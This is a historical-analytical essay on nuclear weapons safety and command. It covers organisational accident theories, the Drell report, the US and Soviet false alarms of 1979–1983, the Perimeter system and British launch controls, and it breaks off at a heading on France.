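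The officers at Malmstrom had made their missiles more likely to work when needed. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that the two schools of accident theory have "talked around each other", partly because they confuse reliability with safety. A crew can make everyone less safe by carrying out its mission reliably. In the always/never dilemma, the officers put "always" ahead of "never", and their organisation then hid the added danger.

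Sagan reports that the commands did not change the relevant procedures after the launch at Vandenberg, the rigging at Malmstrom or the false report about Tampa. American forces repeated the same hazardous operations when they went on alert in October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war. He says that either people did not report the safety problems to their superiors or their superiors did not recognise them. People at Malmstrom concealed the problem, while at Vandenberg the missile flew as planned and nobody saw anything wrong with the test. Better reporting rules might have helped at Malmstrom but would have done little at Vandenberg.

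### What the critics reply

No American weapon has produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and no false warning has started a war. Waltz relies on this record in his debate with Sagan. He points out that every nuclear state once had crude forces and managed to control them. He also argues that governments have every incentive to take good care of their weapons, because an accidental strike on another country could bring retaliation. Sagan accepts that leaders want their weapons to be safe, but he objects that the leaders are not the ones who handle them. The officers at Malmstrom had their own idea of what the crisis required, and those who altered the evidence afterwards had something to lose if the truth came out.

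Craig points out that, for nuclear weapons, only an accidental war could finally confirm normal accident theory, and perhaps nobody would survive to study it. The evidence therefore has to come from near misses, which people can interpret in opposite ways. Craig agrees with Sagan that the close calls of 1962 ended well because of individual common sense, restraint by people outside the organisation and luck. A high reliability theorist might answer that good training produces common sense under pressure, and that the man who drove onto the runway in Wisconsin was an example of the system working. Sagan's cases cannot settle this. He looked for failures, so his cases don't show how many other faults the ordinary routines caught.

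Roberts proposed that an organisation counts as high reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. The Strategic Air Command would pass this test easily. Craig mentions B-52 sorties of some 20 million miles at the time of the Cuban crisis without a reported accident. But Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation would pass, because one can imagine a disaster in every second of its working day. They prefer to compare accident rates for the same activity over the same operating time, and they note that by this measure landing on an aircraft carrier, a favourite example of high reliability, is fairly dangerous.

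They also question whether carriers and air traffic control are good models for a missile force. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its flights, and its main goal is to launch and land aircraft safely. In war that changes, and they give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in the organisations they studied knew almost everything technical about what they were doing. That was not true of the nuclear weapons organisations, where two of Sandia's leading safety engineers had not heard of many of the accidents and incidents in the military's own files. A force that must be ready to fire within minutes also has little of the slack that makes air traffic control safe. The good record of carriers and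 controllers therefore offers rather little reassurance about nuclear weapons.

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are badly defined and that it appears to be wrong in some respects. He adds that writers who bring in group interests and power have replaced the theory rather than extended it. This criticism applies to Sagan, but it may do little harm to his main point, because the idea of interactive complexity isn't needed to explain why someone would alter the evidence at Malmstrom. If Hopkins is right, there is much less support for the claim that nuclear accidents are inevitable, but the explanation of why organisations fail to learn from them still holds without Perrow's theory.

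Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy. He is right that redundancy adds complexity, but engineers can also remove the hazard, replace a dangerous material or loosen the coupling, and these changes often make a system simpler. Ending the airborne alert was such a change, because once no bomber flew over Thule with hydrogen bombs on board, a crash there could no longer look like an attack.

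Sagan later applied his argument to the guards at nuclear sites. He suggested that more guards may give less security if one cause can defeat all of them, if each leaves the work to the others, or if managers feel safe enough to take new risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as guards were added and found support for two of these three effects. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the argument proves only that managers should think carefully about the size of a guard force. It doesn't prove that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit, as Sagan acknowledged. The Minot flight is a real example of people leaving a check to one another. In his review in The American Scholar, Sagan added that each new precaution can give operators a false sense of confidence.

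In the passage that Milan reprints, Sagan says the military did better than anyone should reasonably have expected, though less well than people believed at the time. He blames the inherent limits of organisations for the shortcomings and says explicitly that incompetence was not the cause. This is a large concession to the high reliability side. The two sides still disagree about how much of the good result the organisations earned, and the archives may never settle that.

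### The long fight for safer warheads

The armed services and the weapons laboratories did learn something about warhead design. In 1972 engineers at Sandia developed a design to meet Walske's numerical limits. It combined two stronglinks with a weaklink, which guards against a common-mode failure. The design entered the stockpile in 1977 in an Air Force bomb, the B61-5.

By 1973 specialists had identified ways to make the older weapons safer, but the government did not start modifying them until 1984. A presidential task group under William Clark called this delay "distressing" in 1985. In 1988 another panel, under Gordon Moe, warned that attention to safety had waned and that the potential for a nuclear weapon accident would remain unacceptably high until the government resolved the open problems.

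Sagan's heroes are Stan Spray and Bob Peurifoy, senior Sandia engineers who spent years pressing for safer weapons. Senior Air Force officers and civilians often opposed them for fear of losing readiness. Spray and Peurifoy also had to fight the tendency of organisations to cover up their own failures.

Some of the resistance came from ordinary budgeting. The programme for improving old weapons had limited money, and the government gave priority to building new ones. Officials saw little reason to spend money on weapons they expected to replace, but many of these stayed in service for years without meeting current safety standards.

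The dispute became public in the spring of 1990. The laboratories had recommended keeping one type of missile, the SRAM-A, off bombers on runway alert, and urgently modifying nuclear artillery shells in Europe. In May, Energy Department officials told a Senate committee that several types of warhead had had safety problems but that all the weapons were now safe. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut this claim. At the same hearing, the department's most senior nuclear weapons official conceded that the department would "probably" retire one of the missiles in question.

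The House Armed Services Committee then asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to investigate. Their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (December 1990), is usually known as the Drell report. It commended the two departments because no American weapon had spread plutonium in an accident after 1968, and it praised the services' care and professionalism. But the physicists were concerned that officials had known of serious problems for at least a decade without dealing with them.

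The organisations learned so little partly because of who sat on the safety committees. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the two joint groups that reviewed its safety, and most of the members usually reported to that service. The physicists wrote that this built in "career conflict-of-interest issues". The Energy Department was the one department that could have argued back, but it was weakened because its top post for nuclear weapons had been vacant, or filled only on an acting basis, for more than three years.

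The panel also examined the warhead of the new Trident II submarine missile. In 1983 its designers had chosen ordinary high explosive over the insensitive kind and placed the warheads close to a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. By 1990 specialists better understood how uncertain their accident estimates were, and the panel called for a national review of whether to redesign the missile.

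Some repairs took more than ten years, but the panel called the repair of the artillery shells exemplary because officials had acted so quickly once they understood the problem. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, judged in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995) that the government had mostly resolved the Drell panel's concerns. Much of the improvement came from retiring older weapons, which the end of the Cold War had made easier. A high reliability theorist can fairly say that the system corrected itself, though it needed engineers from another department, several outside panels and the end of the Cold War to do so.

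### What reaches the top

Suppose that news of an incident has to pass through five levels of command before it reaches the secretary of defense, and that people at each level pass on 70 percent of what they hear. The secretary then learns of

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17,

or about one incident in six. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. It is enough that at each level people leave out some of what looks minor or embarrassing.

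The losses change what silence is worth as evidence. Imagine a secretary who thinks it equally likely that the system is safe or unsafe. In a safe system, a serious incident happens in 10 percent of years, and in an unsafe one, in 80 percent. A year goes by with no news. If every incident reached the secretary, the chance that the system is safe would now be

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82 percent.

If only one incident in six is reported to the top, a quiet year is almost as likely with an unsafe system as with a safe one, so it should raise a secretary's confidence that the system is safe only from 50 to 53 percent. A secretary who does not know how much the ranks leave out will be 82 percent confident. These numbers are only illustrations, but the error always makes the secretary too confident that the system is safe, and more quiet years make it worse.

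The incidents leaders do hear about are also a biased sample. Nobody could hide the explosion at Damascus or the search for the bomb off Palomares, and in both cases the warheads produced no nuclear yield. An altered launch panel leaves no wreckage, so it is easier to hide. Leaders therefore hear mostly about accidents in which the last safeguard held, and much less about occasions when someone had quietly removed one. They could naturally conclude from this record that the safeguards are very strong.

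The Drell panel tried to address this problem by proposing "Red Teams" of specialists who would look for faults in each weapon and in how the services handled it. No member would come from the team that had developed the weapon. If the designers rejected a Red Team's findings, the Red Team could take the dispute to the secretaries of defense and energy. The panel also wanted to require officials in any dispute to prove that a weapon was safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was unsafe.

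## How did Washington and Moscow react to each other's false alarms and failures?

The Drell panel wanted outside specialists from within the US government to challenge official claims about American weapons. In November 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, challenged Washington himself after a false warning of a Soviet missile attack sent American fighters into the air. US officials argued for three weeks about how to answer him. The US government has since declassified many of their memos, so we can compare what they told Moscow with what they told each other.

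### The false warning of 9 November 1979

The United States watched for Soviet missiles with radars and with satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhaust. NORAD, the warning command whose test tape had caused the 1962 scare over Tampa, combined their signals in computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Those computers automatically sent warnings to the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated missiles appeared on the live warning screens. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

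The screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that earlier false warnings had looked odd in some way, but this one looked just like an all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. The command post was a converted Boeing 747 from which he could direct a nuclear war.

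Harold Brown, the defense secretary, described what happened next in a secret report to President Carter. The report went through Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, with a covering memo, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by his military assistant, Colonel William Odom. Within a minute, Brown wrote, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the officers received data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and detecting nothing. The Pentagon's duty director set up a Threat Assessment Conference, an emergency telephone call one level below the call that includes the president. In less than six minutes the participants judged the warning false.

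Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says American bomber and missile forces were on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Brown had reason to play down the incident, but he was writing to the president in secret with the military's records at hand, so his account is probably more reliable.

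The best-known story about the alarm may describe a different night. Robert Gates, who worked on Brzezinski's staff and later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on the way. Odom then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was sure that the United States had to hit back, and he did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

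The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November because Gates blamed exercise tapes. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, when NORAD's computers failed again. The reported number of missiles also jumped suddenly that night while the sensors detected nothing, so his date is at least as plausible.

### Brezhnev's message

On 13 November, Brezhnev's ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought the State Department a message for Carter, which the secretary of state forwarded that evening (Vance, 1979). Brezhnev wrote that the false signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow such incidents. He had read that nobody had informed Carter, the defense secretary or any other responsible official. If so, he wrote, the world could find itself "on the brink of a precipice" without American leaders knowing. He wanted such errors excluded "not 99, but all 100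 per cent".

Brezhnev was relying on the American press. Sources had told the New York Times that the warning was not urgent enough to justify notifying top officials. If Odom did call Brzezinski that night, both the press and Brezhnev were wrong on that point. But Carter does seem to have learned of the alarm only afterwards. Senator Gary Hart of the Armed Services Committee visited NORAD and asked why nobody had told the president or the defense secretary at the time. The briefers replied that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false.

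Brown thought the warning system had worked because it settled the matter in six minutes without waking Carter, which spared him a needless decision about nuclear war. To Brezhnev, the same episode meant that officers had handled a reported nuclear attack on their own. Both views are reasonable, and whether Carter should have been told depends on what one thinks a warning system is for.

### The reply

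Odom thought Brezhnev's message was insincere. In a note to Brzezinski, *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, he called it "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". NATO ministers were due to decide on 12 December whether to deploy new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and Odom expected Moscow to use the alarm to turn the public against them. TASS, the Soviet news agency, had just published a similar commentary. Odom had drafted a sharp reply, while Pentagon officials were trying to toughen a draft by Gates that they found much too soft.

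Brown's report reached the White House about a week after the message and was more candid than Brzezinski's summary of it for Carter. Brzezinski told the president that Brown had concluded "the system has been vindicated", because it had contained and corrected the errors. Brown had found "considerable reassurance" in how people and equipment responded, but he had also written that the incident caused him real concern, that there had been several errors and that the computer system still had bugs. Odom sent the full report along so that Carter could read it, "if only for the record".

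Brown was also too confident about the repair. He told Carter that the military had "eliminated" any possibility of a recurrence by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the Pentagon had refused for lack of funds.

The main dissenter was Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs. On 16 November he wrote a memo, which the State Department (1979) later declassified, about the proposed answer to Brezhnev. False alerts of this kind were not rare, he pointed out, and "there is a complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Then he reversed the roles. Would Washington not worry if it learned that a similar false alert had sent up a dozen Soviet aircraft? He called the draft reply "kindergarten stuff" and asked why the United States had to be so "gratuitously snotty". (It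 is unclear whether the memo ever reached Vance.)

Shulman suggested a more straightforward reply, in which Carter would tell Brezhnev that his concern was understandable and agree that there should be no errors. But Shulman's version also assured Moscow that the incident did not call American control into question and that it showed the safeguards "operate reliably". He took the Soviet fear seriously, yet even he would not admit to Moscow the complacency he had just described to Vance. A government trying to look in control of its weapons will find it hard to be frank with a rival, whatever its officials believe.

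Washington sent the sharper text. According to the National Security Archive, Vance approved it by accident, disliked it and decided not to reopen the question. Even Brzezinski had doubts. Odom had reported Shulman's view that there was no reason to "overload the circuits with another protest", and Brzezinski wrote beside it, "he is right!!" On 4 December a mid-level American diplomat delivered the reply to the Soviet embassy. It described Brezhnev's message as "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under "reliable control", but did not respond to his point about errors.

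Washington had already given its allies the same assurance. In late November the State Department's *TNF* (1979), a cable about the "theater nuclear forces" planned for Europe, instructed American diplomats to describe the controls to NATO governments as proven and to warn that Moscow might use the alarm to cast "unwarranted doubt" on the controls. Sagan found that the cable wrongly attributed the launch of the fighters to an earlier alert that had never occurred.

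The timing and the TASS commentary support Odom's view that Moscow was making propaganda. But on 19 December, too late to influence the NATO meeting, the Soviets privately sent a second note complaining that the Americans had answered a "profound and natural concern" with polemics. Moscow probably wanted to embarrass Washington and was also worried, and Odom was wrong to assume that the wish to embarrass ruled out the worry.

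At four in the morning on 3 October, five weeks before the November alarm, the Pentagon telephoned Odom because a radar on the Oregon coast had apparently detected a missile launched from a submarine. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) (the SIOP was the American nuclear war plan), he told Brzezinski that it was "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes left. No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed without incident. A few weeks earlier, another warning system had reported a track with equally high confidence, but the object was old space debris falling to earth.

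The cause of the October alarm was still unknown two days later, and Odom's *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) mentions no evidence of a malfunction. Odom received calls at the lowest warning level two or three times a year, which supported Shulman's statement that false alerts were common. This experience apparently did not make him more willing to believe that a Soviet leader could find them alarming too.

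### The 46-cent chip

Within seven months NORAD produced three more false warnings, from a different fault. When no missiles were in flight, a small computer at NORAD sent the other command centres a routine message with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May 1980 the computer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip and the poor design of the message. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles.

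The Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter dated 7 June, describes false alarms on 28 May and 3 June. On 28 May one command centre's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and another's briefly showed 9,000. Nobody took action. On 3 June the Strategic Air Command's displays showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes it ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Pentagon's screens later showed 220 land-based missiles, all marked as having already landed. The alarm lasted about half an hour, and the Pacific Command launched its airborne command post.

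Engineers then changed the computer program to recognise the error if it happened again. When it did, on 6 June, the new program did not identify it immediately. In a short White House memo that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), Odom noted that the data were almost identical to those of 3 June and that some crews had again started their engines. NORAD's staff knew there was no attack because the satellites and radars showed no missiles.

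In 1979 Brown had told Carter that the systems "worked as designed", but now he wrote that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that the situation was very serious. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. But he remained confident in the system as a whole, because he thought people would always catch the computers' mistakes. In a later memo, which Time magazine reported on after its release, he told Carter there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer data.

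That was a strong claim to base on four alarms, all in peacetime. Sagan has argued that officers might have reacted more dangerously if a false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis. A coincidence with a test was plausible. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) records that real Soviet launches led the Pentagon to call a Threat Assessment Conference on the evening of 14 March 1980, because the possible path of one missile covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Less than three months later, NORAD's computer falsely reported incoming missiles.

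Brown told Carter that he wanted the Pentagon to be "brutally honest internally" while making its repairs with "a minimum of publicity". He reasoned that further incidents could weaken American confidence in the forces or Soviet perceptions of them. An arsenal deters only if the other side believes it works, so he had a motive to sound sure of it in public even when he was worried.

The same reluctance to invite scrutiny appeared inside the government. When Carter's adviser Stuart Eizenstat proposed a White House study of accidental nuclear war, Odom (1980) advised against it in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*. He wrote that the matter should stay "in the Pentagon where it belongs" and that a study could open debates about the vulnerability of the command system, "debates we cannot win".

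Reporters asked Pentagon officials in June whether an American alert, set off by a false warning, might show up on Soviet screens and start a chain reaction. One official, unnamed in press reports, would not rule it out. "I hope they have as secure a system as we do," he said. He took the American system as the standard even though it had just produced three false alarms. But he recognized a point missing from the reply to Brezhnev, which was that when Washington put its bombers on alert by mistake, its safety depended partly on how well Soviet officers judged what they saw. Each government therefore had a legitimate interest in the quality of the other's warning computers.

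Dobrynin raised the new alarms with Edmund Muskie, who had succeeded Vance. Muskie answered that there was no danger of war because human judgment came between the signal and any decision.

### What Moscow did not say about its own alarms

Brezhnev's own forces had not met his demand for no errors. On 13 January 1978, a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To show him how it worked, the commander ran the main computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data depicted a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. Officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. In March 1979 the Soviet system treated the path of an American missile, which it used for calibration, as a real attack.

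Both events appear in the work of Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces. His *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) describes a fragmentary record drawn mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, with almost no documents. If his sources are right, the Soviet Union had twice made a mistake much like NORAD's in the two years before Brezhnev complained. Brezhnev may not have known, because the alarms reached the General Staff but perhaps no one told the Kremlin. He accused the American military of the same failure to inform its political leaders.

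Soviet designers thought highly of their own controls. According to an interview Podvig conducted, they aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Like Walske's one in a million, this was a target, and nobody could have tested whether the system met it. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty rocket forces command centres a false order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the mistake. The other, which commanded a missile division, put its unit on alert.

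The physical safety record of the weapons was also mixed. By Podvig's account, Soviet bombers never flew patrols with nuclear weapons on board, so the Soviet Union avoided accidents like those at Palomares and Thule. But it lost three submarines carrying 25 nuclear weapons at sea. In September 1977, a crew in Kamchatka damaged the fuel tanks of a nuclear-armed missile while loading it onto a submarine. The missile caught fire and exploded, and the warhead landed in the water intact. Three years later, a similar accident happened on land at Damascus, Arkansas. Each side could have cited the other's accident as proof of bad practice and its own as proof of good warhead design.

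### September 1983

The most famous Soviet false alarm happened on the night of 26 September 1983, at the command centre for the early-warning satellites. A computer indicated first one missile and then several rising from the United States. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment, and they found no malfunction. But the satellite pictures did not show a launch, and he reported the alarm as false. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

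Podvig thinks the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), for example, presents him as the only thing that stopped a Soviet launch. Podvig's argument is based on the Soviet launch procedure. In peacetime, the missiles could not physically receive a launch order. If an alarm seemed credible, the leaders would hold a conference call and could send a "preliminary command", which only opened the channels for a launch order. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before deciding whether to fire. So even if Petrov had reported a real attack and everyone above him had agreed, Podvig expects that the most serious result would have been the preliminary command.

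This is a strong argument if the procedure worked as he describes, but he relies heavily on people who helped build or run the system, and they may remember it too favorably. Soviet leaders also had the technical means to launch on warning alone, though Podvig thinks doing so would have been extremely risky. The months around the alarm were unusually tense. American reviewers concluded, in a study released in 2015, that Washington might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger" in 1983 because Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. Petrov's judgment mattered less than people often say, but a calm report from him was surely better than a frightened one.

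Petrov later gave several reasons for his doubts. A surprise attack was unlikely, a real one would involve far more than a few missiles, and the satellite system was new and unproven. Simple arithmetic supports him. Let *a* be the number of real attacks an officer expects in a year, and *f* the number of false warnings. The chance that a given warning is real is then

*a* / (*a* + *f*).

Suppose there are 2.5 false warnings a year, roughly the rate at which Odom got calls, and the officer puts the chance of an attack at one in a thousand per year. Only about one warning in 2,500 would be real. In a severe crisis, the officer might put the chance of an attack within the year at one in two, and then about one warning in six would be real. The sensors and computers are no worse, but the same false signal is much harder to dismiss. The good outcomes of 1979, 1980 and 1983 are therefore only limited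 reassurance that a false alarm in a crisis would end well.

The arithmetic also implies that a less reliable system, with a larger *f*, gives officers more reason to doubt any single alarm. Podvig believes this helped to keep the Soviet Union safe, since its operators widely regarded their equipment as unreliable and trusted it less than the official line suggested. Their distrust also created the risk that Brown worried about, because an officer who has learned to ignore alarms may ignore a true one.

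Moscow did not announce the 1983 alarm. The earliest account that Podvig cites appeared in a Russian military journal in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Brezhnev could complain about the American false alarm in 1979 because newspapers in the United States had reported it within days. American officials had no such reports from the Soviet press. A rival therefore learns more about the failures of an open society than about those of a secretive one.

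### The Perimeter system

American fears about Soviet control centred partly on Perimeter, known in the West as the "Dead Hand". Soviet leaders worried that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation. Perimeter used rockets that would broadcast launch orders directly to missiles in their silos, even if the normal chain of command had broken down. A few officers in a protected bunker could trigger it if they had lost contact with the leadership and nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. According to the National Security Archive, Blair, the former Minuteman launch officer, was troubled to learn that so few people, in such a heavily automated system, could order a launch.

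According to Podvig, Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed a mode in which the system would launch by itself once all the conditions were met, perhaps with no human decision. They would have told Washington when they switched it on, to discourage an attack on the leadership. The idea did not win enough support, and Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the system never operated this way, so someone would still have had to assess the situation and decide whether to launch. He does not know how much freedom the officers in the bunker had.

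Perimeter gave Soviet leaders less reason to fire on the first warning, because retaliation would follow even if they died. Eisenhower had faced the same risk that an attack would kill leaders before they could order retaliation, and he gave some commanders advance permission to fire. Both measures made retaliation more certain but also allowed more people to decide to fire, and a rival could easily see only that second, more alarming effect.

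Moscow added to Washington's uncertainty by never trying to explain that Soviet procedures relied on waiting and confirming, though Podvig doubts that the Americans would have believed it. When the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, Washington was sceptical. American analysts took the new Soviet missiles of the 1970s as preparation for a first strike, but Podvig argues that the Soviet Union had neither the ability nor a plan to carry out such a strike against American strategic forces.

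### After the Soviet collapse

In the 1990s Western governments worried less about a Soviet attack than about whether Russia could still look after its weapons, and began to pay for better security. The theft of uranium from Luch showed that the risk was real. But the Russian military had already brought thousands of short-range nuclear weapons home from abroad and from the other former Soviet republics, during a political and economic upheaval and mostly before any Western help arrived. Podvig knows of no accident during this work and calls it remarkable, though he says some incidents may have gone unreported.

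The decade's best-known scare began on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than earlier rockets from that site and flew towards the North Pole, in view of a Russian early-warning radar, which by all indications produced an alarm. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice apparently never reached the radar's operators. The next day Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorising a nuclear launch, to talk to his commanders during the incident.

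Podvig doubts that anyone activated the terminals that day. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed it, and he has some evidence that aides demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin a day later. Even if Yeltsin had used the suitcase during the alert, standard procedure would have allowed him and his commanders only to issue the preliminary command, and no account claims that they did. The Russian news agency Interfax had added to the confusion by reporting that Russia had shot the rocket down, although Russia had no missile defences in the area. Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

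Norway changed how it announces launches after the incident, so one cause of the alarm was easy to fix. Russian policy has since become harder to interpret. Russia's 2020 doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were heading for Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extended this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks Moscow may have included the wording to make an attacker less certain, and that Russia's basic procedures have probably not changed.

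## Did Britain, France and China trust their own arsenals too?

Washington and Moscow were competing for prestige as well as military advantage, which gave each a special reason to sound sure of its own controls. If officials in the smaller nuclear powers were just as confident, that rivalry cannot fully explain the confidence. Britain is a good test because its government chose not to use the coded locks that Americans came to regard as a basic safeguard.

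### Britain's missing locks

In November 1978 Norman Atkinson, a member of Parliament, asked whether British submarines had devices to stop a commander from firing nuclear weapons on his own initiative. The defence secretary, Fred Mulley, replied that the government was satisfied with its "existing stringent measures", which kept the weapons "under the closest political control". That was his whole answer, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, and he did not say whether the submarines had such devices.

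Lord Kennet tried again in 1995, when Britain was bringing the American-made Trident missile into service. He asked whether it would have permissive action links, or PALs, and whether Britain alone would control them. A minister told him that the government did not comment in detail on such arrangements, but that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent" (Hansard (1995)). This addressed the fear that Washington might control the missiles, but not the fear that a submarine crew might be able to launch them without permission.

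The British government disclosed only in 2007 that its weapons had no PALs. UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms nukes completely operationally independent* reports that crews had armed the Royal Air Force's nuclear bombs by turning a key in a lock much like a bicycle's. Britain withdrew the last of those bombs in 1998 and has relied on Trident since.

In *United Kingdom*, an essay on the British command system, John Gower (2019) explains why Trident has no coded locks. Gower, a retired rear admiral, commanded two submarines and was later the defence ministry's senior policy officer for that system. He wrote that he used only published information to avoid going to prison.

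Britain keeps one of its four missile submarines on patrol at all times, and only the prime minister may order it to fire. But Britain is small, and a massive attack could kill the prime minister, any deputies and the people who would transmit the order. Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter to the commander of each submarine with instructions for that case. Nobody else knows what the letter says, so an enemy can't rule out that it orders retaliation. The threat works only if a submarine can launch when nobody in London is left alive to send a code. Gower says that this policy of "last resort" is why Britain has no physical or electronic PALs, and that each submarine evidently sails with all the information it needs to launch.

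The argument is sound against a lock whose code only London holds, but weaker against one whose code the submarine carries in a sealed container. The second kind of lock would be compatible with last resort, although it would protect less, because a determined crew would have weeks at sea to break into the container.

Britain relies on people and procedure instead. Two operators handle a firing order at every stage, and two officers on board, neither of them the commander, check that it is genuine. If contact with London is lost, the commander may open the letter only after a long and complicated process to establish that the country has been devastated. The Strategic Air Command faced a similar problem at Thule, where a dead radar link could mean either a broken cable or a destroyed base. But the Americans wanted an answer within minutes, whereas a hidden submarine can wait. In peacetime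 its missiles have no targets and are at several days' notice to fire. A false warning of attack is therefore much less dangerous for Britain than for a state that plans to launch on warning.

How much protection does the need for several people give? Suppose that a wrongful launch would take five of them, and that each would knowingly take part with a chance *r* of one in a hundred. If they decided independently, the chance that all five would agree would be

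*r*⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

But a crew that mistakenly believed London had been destroyed would act together, because the same evidence would have misled them all. If the chance of that is *s*, the total chance is about *r*⁵ + *s*. Even if *s* is one in a million, it is ten thousand times larger than *r*⁵. Choosing loyal officers reduces *r* but not *s*, which depends on how good the procedure is for recognising that the country has been destroyed. The government keeps the details of that procedure secret.

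Gower himself has no doubts about the system. In more than fifty years of patrols, he writes, it has never failed to deliver a test firing message, and its reliability would be "the envy of every other government output". The evidence for this comes from firing drills on each patrol and from a body outside the chain of command, though still inside the ministry, that has analysed every patrol since 1968. Gower concedes that nobody can rehearse the whole system under the conditions that would follow a nuclear attack.

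The drills, though, test whether an order gets through, so they are evidence about the "always" side of the always/never dilemma. When Gower lists what a credible deterrent needs, he says the warhead must detonate when ordered and puts the "never" requirement in brackets: "and obviously doesn't at any time unless ordered".

Ministers have kept to similar wording. In 2020 James Heappey, a defence minister, told Parliament that only the prime minister can authorise firing and that the submarine's commander must confirm that the order is genuine (Parallel Parliament's copy of his written answer, *Nuclear Submarines*, 2020). Luke Pollard, another defence minister, repeated the first point in February 2026 (Hansard, *Nuclear Deterrent*, 2026). Both statements are about who has the right to give the order. Atkinson asked in 1978 who was physically able to fire, and by Gower's account the people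 on board the submarine are.

### Counting British accidents

Britain's record of nuclear weapon accidents has grown whenever people outside the Ministry of Defence have examined it. In 1992 the ministry's chief scientific adviser, Sir Ronald Oxburgh, referred to "some twenty" accidents and incidents since 1960. In July 2001 the defence secretary published a table of seven accidents since 1966 and said that none had released radioactive material. In October 2003 the ministry gave Parliament a fuller list with 27 entries, and its introduction includes both earlier figures. The campaign group Nukewatch reproduces the list in *UK Nuclear Weapon Safety*. The Guardian had campaigned for six years to get it, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *The history of accidents in the UK’s nuclear weapons programme*.

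It is still the only official list. *Playing with Fire* (Burt, 2017) describes 110 accidents, near misses and dangerous occurrences over 65 years. The study was written for the Nuclear Information Service, which campaigns on the dangers of British nuclear weapons, and it also covers accidents with American weapons in Britain, including one at Lakenheath.

The totals don't show that the ministry hid three-quarters of its accidents, because they count different things. The figure of seven covers accidents, while Oxburgh included lesser incidents and Burt also counts near misses. Scientists for Global Responsibility, which shares Burt's concerns, makes the more damaging point that Britain has no central record of such events and that the records from before 1960 are especially patchy. Officials who assured Parliament that the measures were stringent did not have a complete record of when those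 measures had failed.

### The French "nuclear monarchy"

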